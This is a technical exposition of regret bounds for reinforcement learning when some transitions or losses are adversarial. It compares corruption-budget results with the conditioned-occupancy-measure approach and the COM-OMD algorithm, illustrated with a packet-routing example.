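Lykouris and colleagues gave the first sublinear regret guarantee for bandit feedback when transitions can deviate from a fixed model. Ignoring factors of S, A and H, their regret bound is of order C√K + C², where C is the number of corrupted episodes out of K. The bound is uninformative once C reaches √K, which is 100 corrupted episodes out of 10,000.

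Chen and colleagues removed the product of C and √K from the bound. Their bound is √K + C², even if the adversary sees the learner's action before deciding what to corrupt. If the adversary must decide before seeing the learner's policy for the episode, the corruption term is (1 + C^P)(C^P + C^r), where C^P measures changes to the transitions and C^r measures changes to the rewards. Corrupting only the rewards then adds only C^r. But the algorithm is computationally inefficient, and corrupted transitions still make the bound uninformative once C^P exceeds √K.

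For a learner that knows C in advance, Wu and colleagues proved a bound that is linear in C, of order $\sqrt{SAK}+S^2A+CSA$, ignoring logarithms. They also used a bandit problem with A actions to prove that some linear dependence on C is unavoidable. If the learner tries every action at least C times, it uses about CA episodes on actions that may be inferior. If it tries some action fewer than C times, the adversary could have falsified every observation of that action. The learner might then never discover that this action was the best one, and its regret would grow in proportion to K. Seminar slides on this work, *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruptions and Applications to Block MDP* (Zhang, 2021), give the corresponding lower bound for MDPs as CSA, up to a constant, once K is at least 2CSA.

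A learner rarely knows C. Wu and colleagues proved that, when the adversary can act after seeing each action, an algorithm that guarantees regret of $\sqrt K+K^\alpha C^\beta$ for every C and K without knowing C must have α + β/2 of at least 1. This allows √K + C² but rules out √K + C. Wei and colleagues achieved √K + C without knowing C, but their adversary has to decide before each episode, using only what happened in earlier ones.

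All of these bounds also count changes to the losses or rewards as corruption, so they can become linear when the losses vary freely, even if the transitions never change. Jin and colleagues removed this weakness with an algorithm whose regret is of order √K + C^P for any sequence of losses, and they later extended the result to learners that don't know C^P.

Ye and colleagues extended the √K + C rate to environments too large for a table of states. Their corruption term is the product of C, H and the "eluder dimension", which roughly measures how many different situations a learner may have to see before it can predict the rest. For linear MDPs, in which d features determine the transitions, they prove a lower bound of order HdC, which matches their upper bound's dependence on corruption.

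More recent work gives sharper results for corrupted losses and rewards. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) gives regret of order $U+\sqrt{UC}$, where C measures corruption of the losses and U grows only logarithmically with K if the best actions are clearly better than the others. The corruption term grows with √C instead of C, but the transitions must stay fixed. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) drops the fixed budget and assumes that each observed reward is false with a fixed probability below one half. Its algorithm discards extreme rewards before averaging, which limits the damage from false rewards but doesn't address altered transitions. To handle altered transitions, Wang and colleagues dropped the budget and accepted a bound that is exponential in H.

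### How the learner allows for corruption

In a fixed environment, a learner can estimate each transition probability by counting. After m visits to a state and action, its estimate $\bar p$ has an error of order 1/√m. If an adversary alters some of those visits by a total amount C^P, it can shift the estimate by roughly another C^P/m. Jin and colleagues therefore widen the interval around each estimate to

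$$16\sqrt{\frac{\bar p\,\log\iota}{m}}+64\cdot\frac{C^P+\log\iota}{m},$$

with a maximum width of 1, where log ι is a logarithmic factor. The learner considers every transition function that fits inside these intervals, and the base model is very likely to be among them. Ignoring the constant 64, a corruption budget of 50 adds 0.5 to the interval after 100 visits but only 0.005 after 10,000. A small budget thus delays learning without stopping it.

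Wider intervals are not enough if the losses are also adversarial. The learner estimates each loss by dividing what it observed by the highest visit probability that its intervals allow. If the intruder steers packets into a router that should be hard to reach, the learner divides by too small a number, overestimates the losses there, and may avoid a router that the best policy would use. Jin and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a bonus from the estimated losses. The bonus is larger for states the learner expects to visit rarely. The right bonus depends on how much the adversary altered the current episode, but the learner knows only the total over all episodes. It therefore subtracts the largest bonus it could need, but does so in only C^P/(2H) episodes for each range of visit probabilities.

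If the learner doesn't know the total either, it can search for it. Wei and colleagues' method runs several copies of an algorithm, each with a different assumed limit on C, such as √K, 2√K and 4√K. It picks one copy at random in each episode, and each doubling of the limit halves the chance of being picked. A copy that runs in one eighth of the episodes is exposed to only about one eighth of the corruption, so it needs to allow for only that much. If a copy earns clearly less than one with a higher limit, its own limit must be too low, and the method drops it and restarts. The search adds only logarithmic factors to the regret.

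### Two attackers, 10,000 episodes

Suppose the packet network from the earlier examples has H = 30 decisions, so each packet makes 29 moves. Over 10,000 episodes, the total loss is at most 300,000.

In the *one-step attack*, an intruder controls only the move out of layer 15. Normally the packet goes north or south on this move with equal probability, whichever link it takes. The intruder sends every packet north in odd episodes and south in even ones. The other 28 moves never change.

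In the *100-episode attack*, the intruder controls the whole network, but only in 100 episodes. Each link normally leads to one particular router, but in those episodes the intruder sends every packet to the other router at every move.

| Measure of corruption | One-step attack | 100-episode attack |
|---|---|---|
| Altered episodes (Lykouris and colleagues) | 10,000 | 100 |
| Altered steps (Wu and colleagues) | 10,000 | 2,900 |
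| Summed differences, C^P (Jin and colleagues) | 10,000 | 5,800 |
| Largest change per episode, times H (Wei and colleagues) | 150,000 | 3,000 |

The two values of C^P are fairly close at K = 10,000 but diverge as K grows. If the one-step attack continues for a million episodes, its C^P reaches a million. If the other intruder stops after 100 episodes, its C^P stays at 5,800, and that corruption's share of the average regret shrinks towards zero.

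Wei and colleagues scale rewards so that each episode's total is at most 1, which means the regret can't exceed 10,000. For the 100-episode attack, √K + C is 3,100, which is below that limit, so the rate is informative. For the one-step attack, it is about 150,000, or fifteen times the limit, so the rate gives no useful bound on the regret.

These figures leave out factors of S, A and H, which can be very large. Jin and colleagues' theorem multiplies C^P by $H|S|^4|A|$, where |S| is the number of routers in all layers, 59 in this network. That factor exceeds 700 million, so at 10,000 episodes the theorem guarantees nothing against either attack. The bound would take more than 100 billion episodes to fall below the largest possible loss under the 100-episode attack, and would never fall below it under the one-step attack.

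No link can have more than K visits, and in the one-step attack C^P equals K. The corruption term in the confidence intervals therefore stays above 1, and every interval covers the whole range from 0 to 1, even for the 28 moves that the intruder never touched. C^P is a single total that does not show where the changes happened, so the learner has to distrust every step equally.

This caution can be far greater than the attack warrants. Wang and colleagues trace the C^P penalty to the use of a single average transition function, which can give the wrong average loss for a policy. But a policy's expected loss is linear in the transition function of any one step, so if only one step varies and the losses are fixed, the average transition function gives exactly the right average loss for every policy.

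The few-steps model gives a useful bound for the one-step attack but not for the 100-episode attack. In the one-step attack, a learner that knows which step is adversarial can keep its regret to order √K, however extreme the changes. In the 100-episode attack, all 29 moves count as adversarial even though 9,900 episodes are untouched. The fully adversarial rate $\sqrt{A^HSK}$ is then about 4.6 million, far above the largest possible loss of 300,000.

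A corruption budget suits an attacker who occasionally gains access to the whole system, while the few-steps model suits one who permanently controls a particular part of it. Neither model helps against an attacker who rewrites one randomly chosen step in each episode, because the total corruption C^P then grows in proportion to the number of episodes K, and every step counts as adversarial.

### Competing with the base model or the altered one

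Whether the learner can avoid linear regret in such cases also depends on which environment is used for the comparison. Chen and colleagues, Wei and colleagues, and Ye and colleagues all compare the learner with the best policy for the uncorrupted base model, which makes sense if the corruption only obscures the environment that matters. Jin and colleagues instead evaluate both the learner and the comparison policy in the corrupted environment, as do the regret formulas for the few-steps model. The two kinds of regret differ by at most the order of the total corruption of losses and transitions. That difference is small when attacks are rare, but it can account for all of the regret when a step is always attacked.

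Suppose that in one base model the upper link at step 15 leads to a fast route and the lower link to a slow one, and that in a second base model these are reversed. In both cases, an intruder replaces the move at that step with a fair coin toss in every episode. The learner sees the same data in both cases, so it can't tell which link is faster in the base model. In at least one case it will choose the slow link in half or more of the episodes on average, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret against the base model.

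In the altered environment, the same attack does not harm learning. The odds of the coin toss never change, so C^P is zero and the learner faces an ordinary MDP. If the intruder varies the odds, C^P grows, but the learner can still avoid linear regret when only one step is affected. Schlisselberg and colleagues point out that the best budget bounds are linear even if only one step is fully adversarial. These bounds are therefore loose for regret measured in the altered environment.

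### Slowly changing environments

Research on non-stationary environments uses another kind of budget, which also fails here. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the variation budget, V, as the total change between consecutive episodes. Researchers usually measure performance by dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best policy for each episode. *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (2025) proves a bound of order $K^{2/3}V^{1/3}$ for a related problem, where K is the number of episodes, and notes that it agrees with results for non-stationary MDPs. This bound is sublinear in K only if V grows more slowly than K. In the one-step attack, the transition probabilities change by 2 between consecutive episodes, so V is about 20,000 and the bound is about 12,600, which is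 more than K.

Better algorithms can't solve the problem for dynamic regret either. When the intruder tosses a coin before each of 10,000 episodes to choose the bad link, any learner's dynamic regret is about 10,000, compared with an ordinary regret of about 80. Variation budgets are useful for gradual change. For example, if the probability of going north falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 10,000 episodes, V is only 2, although C^P is about 5,000.

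## What stays the same across episodes when some steps are adversarial?

When an intruder rewrites one step of the packet network in every episode, a policy's probability of visiting the routers beyond that step can change between episodes. The standard algorithms for adversarial losses require that probability to be fixed. Schlisselberg and colleagues instead use the probability of a visit given where the adversarial steps would send the packet. This depends only on the policy and the steps that never change, so for a given policy it is the same in every episode.

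### Choosing visit probabilities instead of actions

The occupancy measure of a policy π lists the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step h:

$$q_h^\pi(s,a)=\Pr[s_h=s,\ a_h=a].$$

The expected loss of an episode is then a weighted sum:

$$V^\pi(p,\ell)=\sum_{h,s,a}q_h^\pi(s,a)\,\ell_h(s,a).$$

This sum is linear in q, so the average of two occupancy measures has the average of their losses. Averaging two policies' action probabilities does not generally average their losses. Suppose the upper link from the gateway always leads to the north router and the lower link to the south router. At north, the upper link has a loss of 0 and the lower link a loss of 1, and at south the losses are reversed. A policy that always takes the upper link and a policy that always takes the lower link both have a loss of 0. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that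 chooses each link with probability 1/2 at every router, and its expected loss is 1/2. Averaging their occupancy measures puts probability 1/2 on "north, upper" and 1/2 on "south, lower", so the loss is still 0.

This average belongs to a real policy, which division recovers:

$$\pi_h(a\mid s)=\frac{q_h(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}q_h(s,a')}.$$

At north it gives 0.5/0.5 = 1 for the upper link, and at south it gives 1 for the lower link.

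*Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes* (Rosenberg and Mansour, 2019) gives three conditions that determine which lists of probabilities are occupancy measures, using a version of q that also records the next state. The entries at each step must sum to 1, the probability of entering a state must equal the probability of leaving it, and the entries must imply the true transition probabilities. These conditions are linear equations for a given transition function, so the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a convex set with flat sides. This polytope stays the same across episodes if the transitions do.

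The learner's task is now an online linear optimisation problem: in each round it picks a point from a fixed convex set and suffers a loss that is linear in that point. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition* (2019) uses this reduction to apply standard methods for such problems. One of them, online mirror descent, picks the next measure by

$$q^{k+1}=\arg\min_{q\in\Delta}\ \eta\sum_{h,s,a}q_h(s,a)\,\ell_h^k(s,a)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^k),$$

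where Δ is the polytope, η is the learning rate, and the KL divergence measures how far q is from the previous choice. The learner moves towards measures that would have lost less in the last episode, but only a little at a time. Under bandit feedback it uses estimated losses, and if it doesn't know the transitions it uses a larger set that allows for every transition function consistent with its data.

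With 30 steps, two routers per layer and two links per router, the learner adjusts about 120 probabilities rather than comparing more than 10¹⁷ deterministic Markov policies. Li and Tsuchiya's near-optimal algorithm also optimises over occupancy measures.

### What one adversarial step breaks

In an example network with H = 3 decisions, the gateway sends each packet to router x with probability 0.8 and to router y with probability 0.2. The second step is adversarial and leads to router u or router v. In odd episodes the adversary sends packets from x to u and from y to v, and in even episodes it does the reverse. To keep the example small, only u and v have two outgoing links.

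Every policy now visits u with probability 0.8 in odd episodes and 0.2 in even ones, so the polytopes for odd and even episodes have no point in common. Schlisselberg and colleagues point out that this creates two difficulties. The occupancy measure of the fixed comparison policy changes between episodes, and the learner no longer has a fixed set to optimise over.

Averaging over episodes doesn't solve the problem, because the losses vary too. Suppose the upper link at u has a loss of 0 in odd episodes and 1 in even ones, the lower link has the reverse, and there are no other losses. Always taking the upper link at u loses 0 in odd episodes and 0.2 in even ones, or 0.1 on average. Always taking the lower link loses 0.8 in odd episodes and 0 in even ones, or 0.4 on average. But the average probability of visiting u is 0.5, and each link has an average loss of 0.5, so a learner that multiplied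 these averages would estimate the same loss, 0.25, for both links.

Policy optimisation, another family of algorithms, has the same problem. It runs a separate copy of a method such as Hedge for each pair of step and state. Each copy adjusts its action probabilities using $Q_h^k(s,a)$, the expected loss from step h onwards if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. Policy optimisation is closely related to TRPO and PPO, two popular methods for training neural-network agents.

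Policy optimisation doesn't choose an occupancy measure, but the proof of its regret bound depends on one. The proof uses an identity that Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour (2026), in *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs*, state for rewards. For losses and a comparison policy π*, it reads

$$V^{\pi^k}-V^{\pi^*}=\sum_{h,s}q_h^{\pi^*}(s)\sum_a\big(\pi_h^k(a\mid s)-\pi_h^*(a\mid s)\big)Q_h^k(s,a),$$

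where $q_h^{\pi^*}(s)$ is the probability that π* visits s at step h. If that weight is the same in every episode, one can add up the inner sums over all episodes first. Hedge keeps each of these totals small, so their weighted sum is small as well. In a proof of this kind, Tiapkin, Chzhen and Stoltz (2024), in *Narrowing the Gap between Adversarial and Stochastic MDPs via Policy Optimization*, remark that they "crucially" used weights that do not depend on the episode.

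With an adversarial step, the weights depend on the episode. In the example, the upper link at u is better by 1 in odd episodes and worse by 1 in even ones. With a small learning rate, the copy of Hedge at u keeps the probability of each link near 1/2, and its own regret, which weights all episodes equally, is almost zero. But packets reach u four times as often in odd episodes. The learner therefore loses about 0.4 in odd episodes and 0.1 in even ones, an average of 0.25, while always taking the upper link loses an average of 0.1. The regret is about 1,500 after 10,000 episodes and grows in proportion to K.

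### Separating the adversary from the policy

The remedy is to keep separate accounts for the different things the adversary might do. Let $\boldsymbol{\Lambda}_h$ be the set of adversarial steps before step h, and $\Lambda_h$ their number. A condition c records the state, the action and the next state at each of them:

$$c=(s_j,a_j,s_{j+1})_{j\in\boldsymbol{\Lambda}_h}.$$

One adversarial step allows up to $S^2A$ conditions. Each further adversarial step multiplies that number by $S^2A$ if it stands apart from the others, but only by $SA$ if it directly follows another, because its state must match the next state recorded for the step before it.

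The feasibility of a condition in episode k is the probability that the adversary's moves agree with it:

$$\varrho_k(c)=\prod_{j\in\boldsymbol{\Lambda}_h}p_j^k(s_{j+1}\mid s_j,a_j).$$

We can imagine that, before the episode begins, the environment draws a next state for every state and action at each adversarial step. Drawing early doesn't change the probabilities of what happens to the agent, because the agent passes through each step only once. A condition c is feasible if the draws match it, whether or not the agent visits the states in c. If the adversary doesn't randomise, $\varrho_k(c)$ is always 0 or 1.

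The conditioned occupancy measure (COM), written $\mu_h(s,a,c)$, is the probability that the agent meets condition c and then takes action a in state s at step h, given that c is feasible. To see why it is the same in every episode, take a trajectory τ that ends with action a in state s at step h. Its probability in episode k is

$$\underbrace{\prod_{j=1}^{h}\pi_j(a_j\mid\text{path so far})\prod_{\substack{j<h\\ j\notin\boldsymbol{\Lambda}}}p_j^{\text{stat}}(s_{j+1}\mid s_j,a_j)}_{\text{the same in every episode}}\;\cdot\;\underbrace{\prod_{j\in\boldsymbol{\Lambda}_h}p_j^k(s_{j+1}\mid s_j,a_j)}_{\varrho_k(c)}.$$

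The last product depends on the trajectory only through its condition. All trajectories with the same condition therefore share the factor $\varrho_k(c)$, and the sum of their remaining factors is $\mu_h(s,a,c)$. Every trajectory has exactly one condition, so adding up over conditions gives the ordinary occupancy measure for the episode:

$$q_h^k(s,a)=\sum_c\mu_h(s,a,c)\,\varrho_k(c).$$

The derivation relies on the rule that the adversary can't treat packets differently according to their earlier route. If it could, the last product would also depend on that route, and the condition would have to include it.

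### The three-step network again

In the example, the condition at the third step consists of the second-layer router the packet came from and where the adversary sent it. The table gives μ for each condition, summed over the two links at the third step. Multiplying these sums by the feasibility gives the actual visit probabilities.

| Condition | μ | Feasibility, odd | Visits, odd | Feasibility, even | Visits, even |
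|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x to u | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| x to v | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| y to u | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| y to v | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.0 | | 1.0 | | 1.0 |

The probability of visiting u through x alternates between 0.8 and 0, while μ stays at 0.8. The same four values of μ work for any other adversary. If an adversary sent packets from x to u with probability 0.3 and from y to u with probability 0.5, the probability of visiting u would be 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.34.

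The entries of μ add up to 2 because they assume different outcomes at x. The entry for "x to u" is the probability of reaching u if x leads there, and the entry for "x to v" is the probability of reaching v if x leads there instead, so each gets the full 0.8. In general, an adversarial step copies the weight of every state and action once for each possible next state. Schlisselberg and colleagues prove by induction that the entries at step h add up to $S^{\Lambda_h}$. With ten states per step and three earlier adversarial steps, the total is 1,000. Multiplying the entries by the feasibilities brings the total back to 1, since the feasibilities of the possible next states for any one state and action sum to 1.

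Giving x and y two links each would not change the total. If a policy took the upper link at x three quarters of the time, the weight of 0.8 would split into 0.6 for the upper link and 0.2 for the lower, and the adversarial step would copy each part twice. The policy, unlike the adversary, can change μ in this way.

The rules for copying weights are linear equations, as are the rules for stochastic steps, so the possible COMs form a polytope that is the same in every episode. The expected loss is linear in μ:

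$$V^\pi(p^k,\ell^k)=\sum_{h,s,a,c}\mu_h(s,a,c)\,\varrho_k(c)\,\ell_h^k(s,a).$$

The product $\varrho_k(c)\,\ell_h^k(s,a)$ acts as the loss for the combination of s, a and c. Like an ordinary adversarial loss, it lies between 0 and 1 and may change arbitrarily from episode to episode. The learner again has a fixed set and a linear loss, and the algorithm COM-OMD runs mirror descent over that set using that loss.

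With no adversarial steps, the only condition is the empty one, and μ is the ordinary occupancy measure. If every step is adversarial, the condition contains the whole path, and μ is the product of the policy's action probabilities. AD-FTRL, the algorithm of Wang and colleagues, optimises that product and treats even the fixed transition probabilities as part of the unknown loss. A COM instead includes the fixed transition probabilities, which the learner can estimate from many episodes.

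### A policy that remembers only the adversarial steps

A COM yields a policy in the same way as an ordinary occupancy measure, by division:

$$\pi_h(a\mid s,c)=\frac{\mu_h(s,a,c)}{\sum_{a'}\mu_h(s,a',c)}.$$

This policy uses the current step and state, as a Markov policy does, together with what happened at the adversarial steps so far. In the example, packets reach u from x only in odd episodes, when the upper link has no loss, and from y only in even episodes, when the lower link has no loss. A policy that chooses the link based on where the packet came from therefore never has a loss, while the best Markov policy loses 0.1 per episode. The losses weighted by feasibility lead to the same choice. After "x to u", the upper link has a weighted loss of 0 in every episode, because the condition isn't feasible when that link is bad. The same is true of the lower link after "y to u".

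If transitions are fixed, then for any policy with memory, some memoryless (Markov) policy has the same occupancy measure. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) prove this under mild conditions in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*. Their example has a single state and two actions, one that continues the episode and one that ends it. A policy that continues exactly three times and then stops needs memory to count its steps. A Markov policy that continues with probability 3/4 also continues three times on average (without discounting), although its episodes vary in length.

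An adversarial step prevents this replacement because the division gives different results in different episodes. In the three-step network, the policy with memory takes the upper link at u in odd episodes and the lower link in even ones. A Markov policy could match it in odd episodes or even ones, but not in both. Dividing separately for each condition gives the same result in every episode.

This leads to the equivalence lemma of Schlisselberg and colleagues, that every history-dependent policy π has the same expected loss as some policy π′ derived from a COM. Computing the COM of π and dividing gives π′. Since the COM does not involve the adversarial transitions, the same π′ works for every episode.

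The written proof of the lemma uses the fact that π and π′ have the same COM without deriving it there, but a short induction over steps fills the gap:

1. Both policies start in the same state with the empty condition.
2. Suppose they reach state s under condition c with the same weight at step h. The division makes π′ split that weight among the actions in the same proportions as π, so $\mu_h(s,a,c)$ is the same for both.
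3. If step h is stochastic, the fixed transition probabilities spread these weights over the next states in the same way for both policies. If it is adversarial, each weight is copied to every possible next state, and the new condition records the move. In both cases the policies reach step h + 1 with equal weights.

Two policies with equal COMs have the same expected loss, whatever the adversary does. Some policy that remembers only the adversarial steps therefore has the same expected loss as the best history-dependent policy in hindsight, and a learner that does nearly as well as every policy of this kind has low history-dependent regret.

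This saves a lot of memory. With two states per step, two actions, and adversarial steps 10 and 30, a general history-dependent policy may choose differently at step 50 for each of 2⁹⁸ possible histories. A policy derived from a COM distinguishes 128 cases, one for each combination of 64 conditions and two current states.

The policy can forget the stochastic steps because their outcomes give no information about the current episode. Suppose the gateway had two links with identical odds, and a policy chose between them by a coin toss and then repeated its choice at u. The replacement policy, which forgets the first choice, would toss a new coin at u. Both policies would visit every state and take every action equally often, and they would have the same expected loss. But the first would always repeat its choice and the second would do so only half the time, so the spread of their losses could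 differ.

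## How does an agent learn with a few known adversarial steps, and how large is its regret?

Conditioned occupancy measures give the learner a set to optimise over and a loss that is linear in its choice. However, the set depends on the transition probabilities of the stochastic steps, which the learner doesn't know, and under bandit feedback the learner sees only the losses along its own path. COM-OMD, the algorithm Schlisselberg and colleagues built on this idea, estimates the transition probabilities and the losses from past episodes. Its regret grows as √K, and the exponential factors in the bound depend on the number of adversarial steps, Λ, instead of the horizon, H. With 3 states, 2 actions and 30 steps, 2 of them adversarial, the bound becomes informative after about 30,000 episodes. If all 30 steps are adversarial, it takes about 100 billion.

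*Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) had already solved the same two problems for fixed transitions. Its algorithm, UOB-REPS, was the first to guarantee regret of order √K with adversarial losses, unknown transitions and bandit feedback. COM-OMD follows the same plan but replaces ordinary occupancy measures with COMs. It needs the list of adversarial steps in advance, because the shape of a COM depends on them.

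### One round of COM-OMD

The user sets in advance the learning rate η, a small constant γ, and δ, which controls the probability that the guarantee fails. The learner starts from a COM that spreads its weight evenly. Episode k then runs as follows.

1. At each step h, the learner draws an action from $\pi_h^k(\cdot\mid s,c)$, where s is the current state and c is the condition, the record of all adversarial steps so far.
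2. For each combination of s, a and c that it met, it computes u, the highest visit probability that its current knowledge of the transitions allows.
3. It divides each observed loss by u + γ to get a loss estimate.
4. It updates its intervals for the stochastic transition probabilities, and with them the set of possible COMs.
5. It shifts its COM away from combinations with high estimated losses and derives the next policy from the result.

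The intervals come from counting. Suppose the learner has taken action a in state s at a stochastic step N times, and a fraction $\bar p$ of those visits led to state s′. The interval for the true probability runs from $\bar p-\epsilon$ to $\bar p+\epsilon$, where

$$\epsilon=2\sqrt{\frac{\bar p\,L}{N-1}}+\frac{14L}{N-1},\qquad L=\ln\frac{KSA}{\delta}.$$

In the three-step network from the last section, the gateway sends each packet to router x with probability 0.8. With a million episodes and δ = 0.01, L is about 20. The half-width ε is then about 0.53 after 1,000 episodes, which is almost useless, but it falls to 0.05 after 36,000 episodes and 0.008 after the full million.

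Each possible next state has its own interval. Earlier algorithms limited only the total error over all next states, which rules out fewer transition functions. With that looser limit, the regret bound that Jin and colleagues could prove for UOB-REPS was larger by a factor of the number of states.

Adversarial steps need no intervals, since a COM contains no transition probabilities for them. For stochastic steps, the learner pools its counts across all conditions, because the transition probabilities don't depend on the condition. For example, a router in a stochastic layer forwards packets with the same odds whatever the intruder did earlier.

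### The set of possible COMs

At a stochastic step, the algorithm splits each weight further by the next state and works with $\mu_h(s,a,s',c)$. The transition probability that these weights imply is

$$\frac{\mu_h(s,a,s',c)}{\sum_{s''}\mu_h(s,a,s'',c)}.$$

The learner requires this ratio to lie inside the interval for s, a and s′. Multiplying through by the denominator turns this into a linear inequality. Together with the rules for passing weights through stochastic steps and copying them at adversarial ones, these inequalities define a polytope, $\Delta_k$.

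This polytope changes as the intervals narrow, but with high probability it always contains the COM of every policy under the true transition probabilities, including that of the best policy in hindsight. The regret proof also has to allow for some lists of weights in the polytope that no real environment could produce, because the probabilities they imply for the same state and action may differ from one condition to another.

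### Estimating the weighted losses

The loss that COM-OMD has to estimate for each combination is $\varrho_k(c)\,\ell_h^k(s,a)$, the ordinary loss multiplied by the feasibility of the condition. The learner never sees the feasibility. It meets the combination s, a, c with probability

$$\mu_h^k(s,a,c)\,\varrho_k(c),$$

where $\mu^k$ is the true COM of the policy it plays. If it divided the observed loss by $\mu_h^k(s,a,c)$ whenever it met the combination, and recorded zero otherwise, the average would be exactly $\varrho_k(c)\,\ell_h^k(s,a)$. It would not have to estimate the feasibility at all. AD-FTRL, the algorithm for fully adversarial environments, relies on the same cancellation, but there the learner knows the number it divides by. Here μ also depends on the stochastic transitions, which the learner knows only approximately.

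Dividing by a best guess is risky because the guess may be too high or too low. Rosenberg and Mansour had tried this for ordinary occupancy measures and could prove only regret of order $K^{3/4}$. UOB-REPS instead divides by an upper bound, and COM-OMD does the same:

$$\hat\ell_h^k(s,a,c)=\frac{\ell_h^k(s,a)}{u_h^k(s,a,c)+\gamma}\ \text{ if the learner met } s,a,c\text{, and 0 otherwise.}$$

The upper bound u (unrelated to the router u) is the largest value of $\mu_h(s,a,c)$ that the current policy could have under any transition function inside the intervals. UOB-REPS computes its version by working backwards from the target state. At each earlier state, it shifts as much probability as the intervals allow towards the next states most likely to lead to the target.

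In their pseudocode, Schlisselberg and colleagues take the maximum over the whole polytope, which includes the COMs of other policies. Read literally, this would make the estimates wrong no matter how much data the learner had. If the current policy takes a link one time in ten and another policy always takes it, the learner would divide by a number about ten times too large. In the proof, they compare u with the true COM of the policy being played, so the maximum has to be for that policy, as in UOB-REPS.

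The constant γ comes from *Explore no more* (Neu, 2015), which studies an ordinary bandit problem. Earlier algorithms needed deliberate random exploration for their guarantees to hold with high probability, not just on average. Neu showed that it is enough to add a small constant γ to the denominator, which caps every estimate at 1/γ.

Suppose the lower link at router v in the three-step network has a loss of 1 in some even-numbered episode. The adversary sends packets from x to v in even episodes, so the condition "x to v" has a feasibility of 1. Packets reach x with probability 0.8, so if the policy takes the lower link half of the time, the true μ for this combination is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Around episode 36,000, the intervals allow packets to reach x with probability up to 0.85, so u = 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425. The recommended γ for a million episodes in this network is about 0.00035, so a packet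 that takes this route yields an estimate of 1/(0.425 + 0.00035), or about 2.35. Packets take this route with probability 0.4, so the estimate averages 0.94, slightly below the true value of 1.

In odd episodes no packet goes from x to v, and the estimate is always 0. This is correct because the feasibility is 0.

The estimates are deliberately too low on average. They fall furthest below the true values where the learner has little data, which makes poorly explored routes look attractive.

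### The update and the next policy

The learner chooses its next COM, $\hat\mu^{k+1}$, by online mirror descent with the estimated losses:

$$\hat\mu^{k+1}=\arg\min_{\mu\in\Delta_k}\ \eta\sum_{h,s,a,c}\mu_h(s,a,c)\,\hat\ell_h^k(s,a,c)+\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\hat\mu^k).$$

The hat on μ marks a COM that the learner chose using estimated transitions. It may differ from the true COM of the resulting policy. Without the constraints of the polytope, this rule would multiply each weight by $e^{-\eta\hat\ell}$. In the example η is also about 0.00035, so a loss estimate of 2.35 cuts the weight by less than 0.1%. The constraints then make the weights consistent again.

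Dividing these weights, as before, gives the policy for the next episode.

### How large the regret is

For adversarial steps anywhere in the episode, Schlisselberg and colleagues set

$$\eta=\gamma=\frac{1}{\sqrt{KSA^{\Lambda+1}}}$$

and prove that, with probability at least 1 − 9δ,

$$\mathcal R_K^{\mathcal H}\le\tilde O\Big(\underbrace{HS^\Lambda\sqrt{KSA^{\Lambda+1}}}_{\text{adversarial term}}+\underbrace{\sqrt{H^4S^2AK}}_{\text{transition term}}+\underbrace{H^3S^2A}_{\text{start-up term}}\Big).$$

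The bound is on history-dependent regret, so it also bounds Markov regret. It holds under bandit feedback on both losses and transitions, and it doesn't depend on the size of the adversary's changes.

The transition term accounts for the regret from learning the stochastic steps. It equals the full UOB-REPS bound, with S denoting the number of states at each step, and doesn't depend on Λ. The start-up term accounts for the regret in early episodes, when the learner has counted few visits. Each additional adversarial step multiplies the adversarial term by $S\sqrt A$ and doesn't change the other two terms.

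With no adversarial steps, the transition term is the largest of the three, so COM-OMD's regret bound matches that of UOB-REPS. Schlisselberg and colleagues call this bound the state of the art for stationary transitions, but Li and Tsuchiya's bound is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{HS}$.

In the earlier example of a one-step attack on the 30-step network, bounds based on the corruption budget never become informative. With S = 2, A = 2 and Λ = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for COM-OMD is the sum of an adversarial term of about 170√K, a transition term of about 2,546√K and a start-up term of about 216,000. After a million episodes the total is about 2.9 million, almost all of it from the 28 moves that the intruder never touched. The largest possible loss is 30 million.

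If the adversarial steps are consecutive, the same algorithm with a different η and γ has a smaller adversarial term:

$$H\sqrt{KS^{\Lambda+2}A^{\Lambda+1}}.$$

This is the bound stated in the theorem. The last line of the proof has $H\sqrt{K(SA)^{\Lambda+1}}$ instead, which is smaller by a factor of √S. But the lemmas before that line contain a factor of S² where the smaller bound would need S, so they support only the theorem's bound.

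### Four sources of regret

The proof splits the regret into four parts, as the proof for UOB-REPS did. Write μ* for the COM of the best policy in hindsight, and leave out the indices:

$$\mathcal R_K^{\mathcal H}=\underbrace{\sum(\mu^k-\hat\mu^k)\varrho\ell}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{\sum\hat\mu^k(\varrho\ell-\hat\ell)}_{\text{learner's bias}}+\underbrace{\sum(\hat\mu^k-\mu^*)\hat\ell}_{\text{mirror-descent regret}}+\underbrace{\sum\mu^*(\hat\ell-\varrho\ell)}_{\text{benchmark's bias}}.$$

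All the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the learner's true loss, Σμᵏϱℓ, minus that of the best policy, Σμ*ϱℓ.

The estimation error arises because the learner plans with slightly wrong transition probabilities. To bound it, Schlisselberg and colleagues replace the true probabilities with the learner's, one stochastic step at a time. Each replacement changes the result by at most the interval width times the probability of a visit there. Intervals are wide only where visits have been few, so these products add up slowly, to about $S\sqrt{AK}$ over K episodes. Errors at up to H earlier steps affect the visits to any one step, and H steps have losses, which gives a transition term of $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$.

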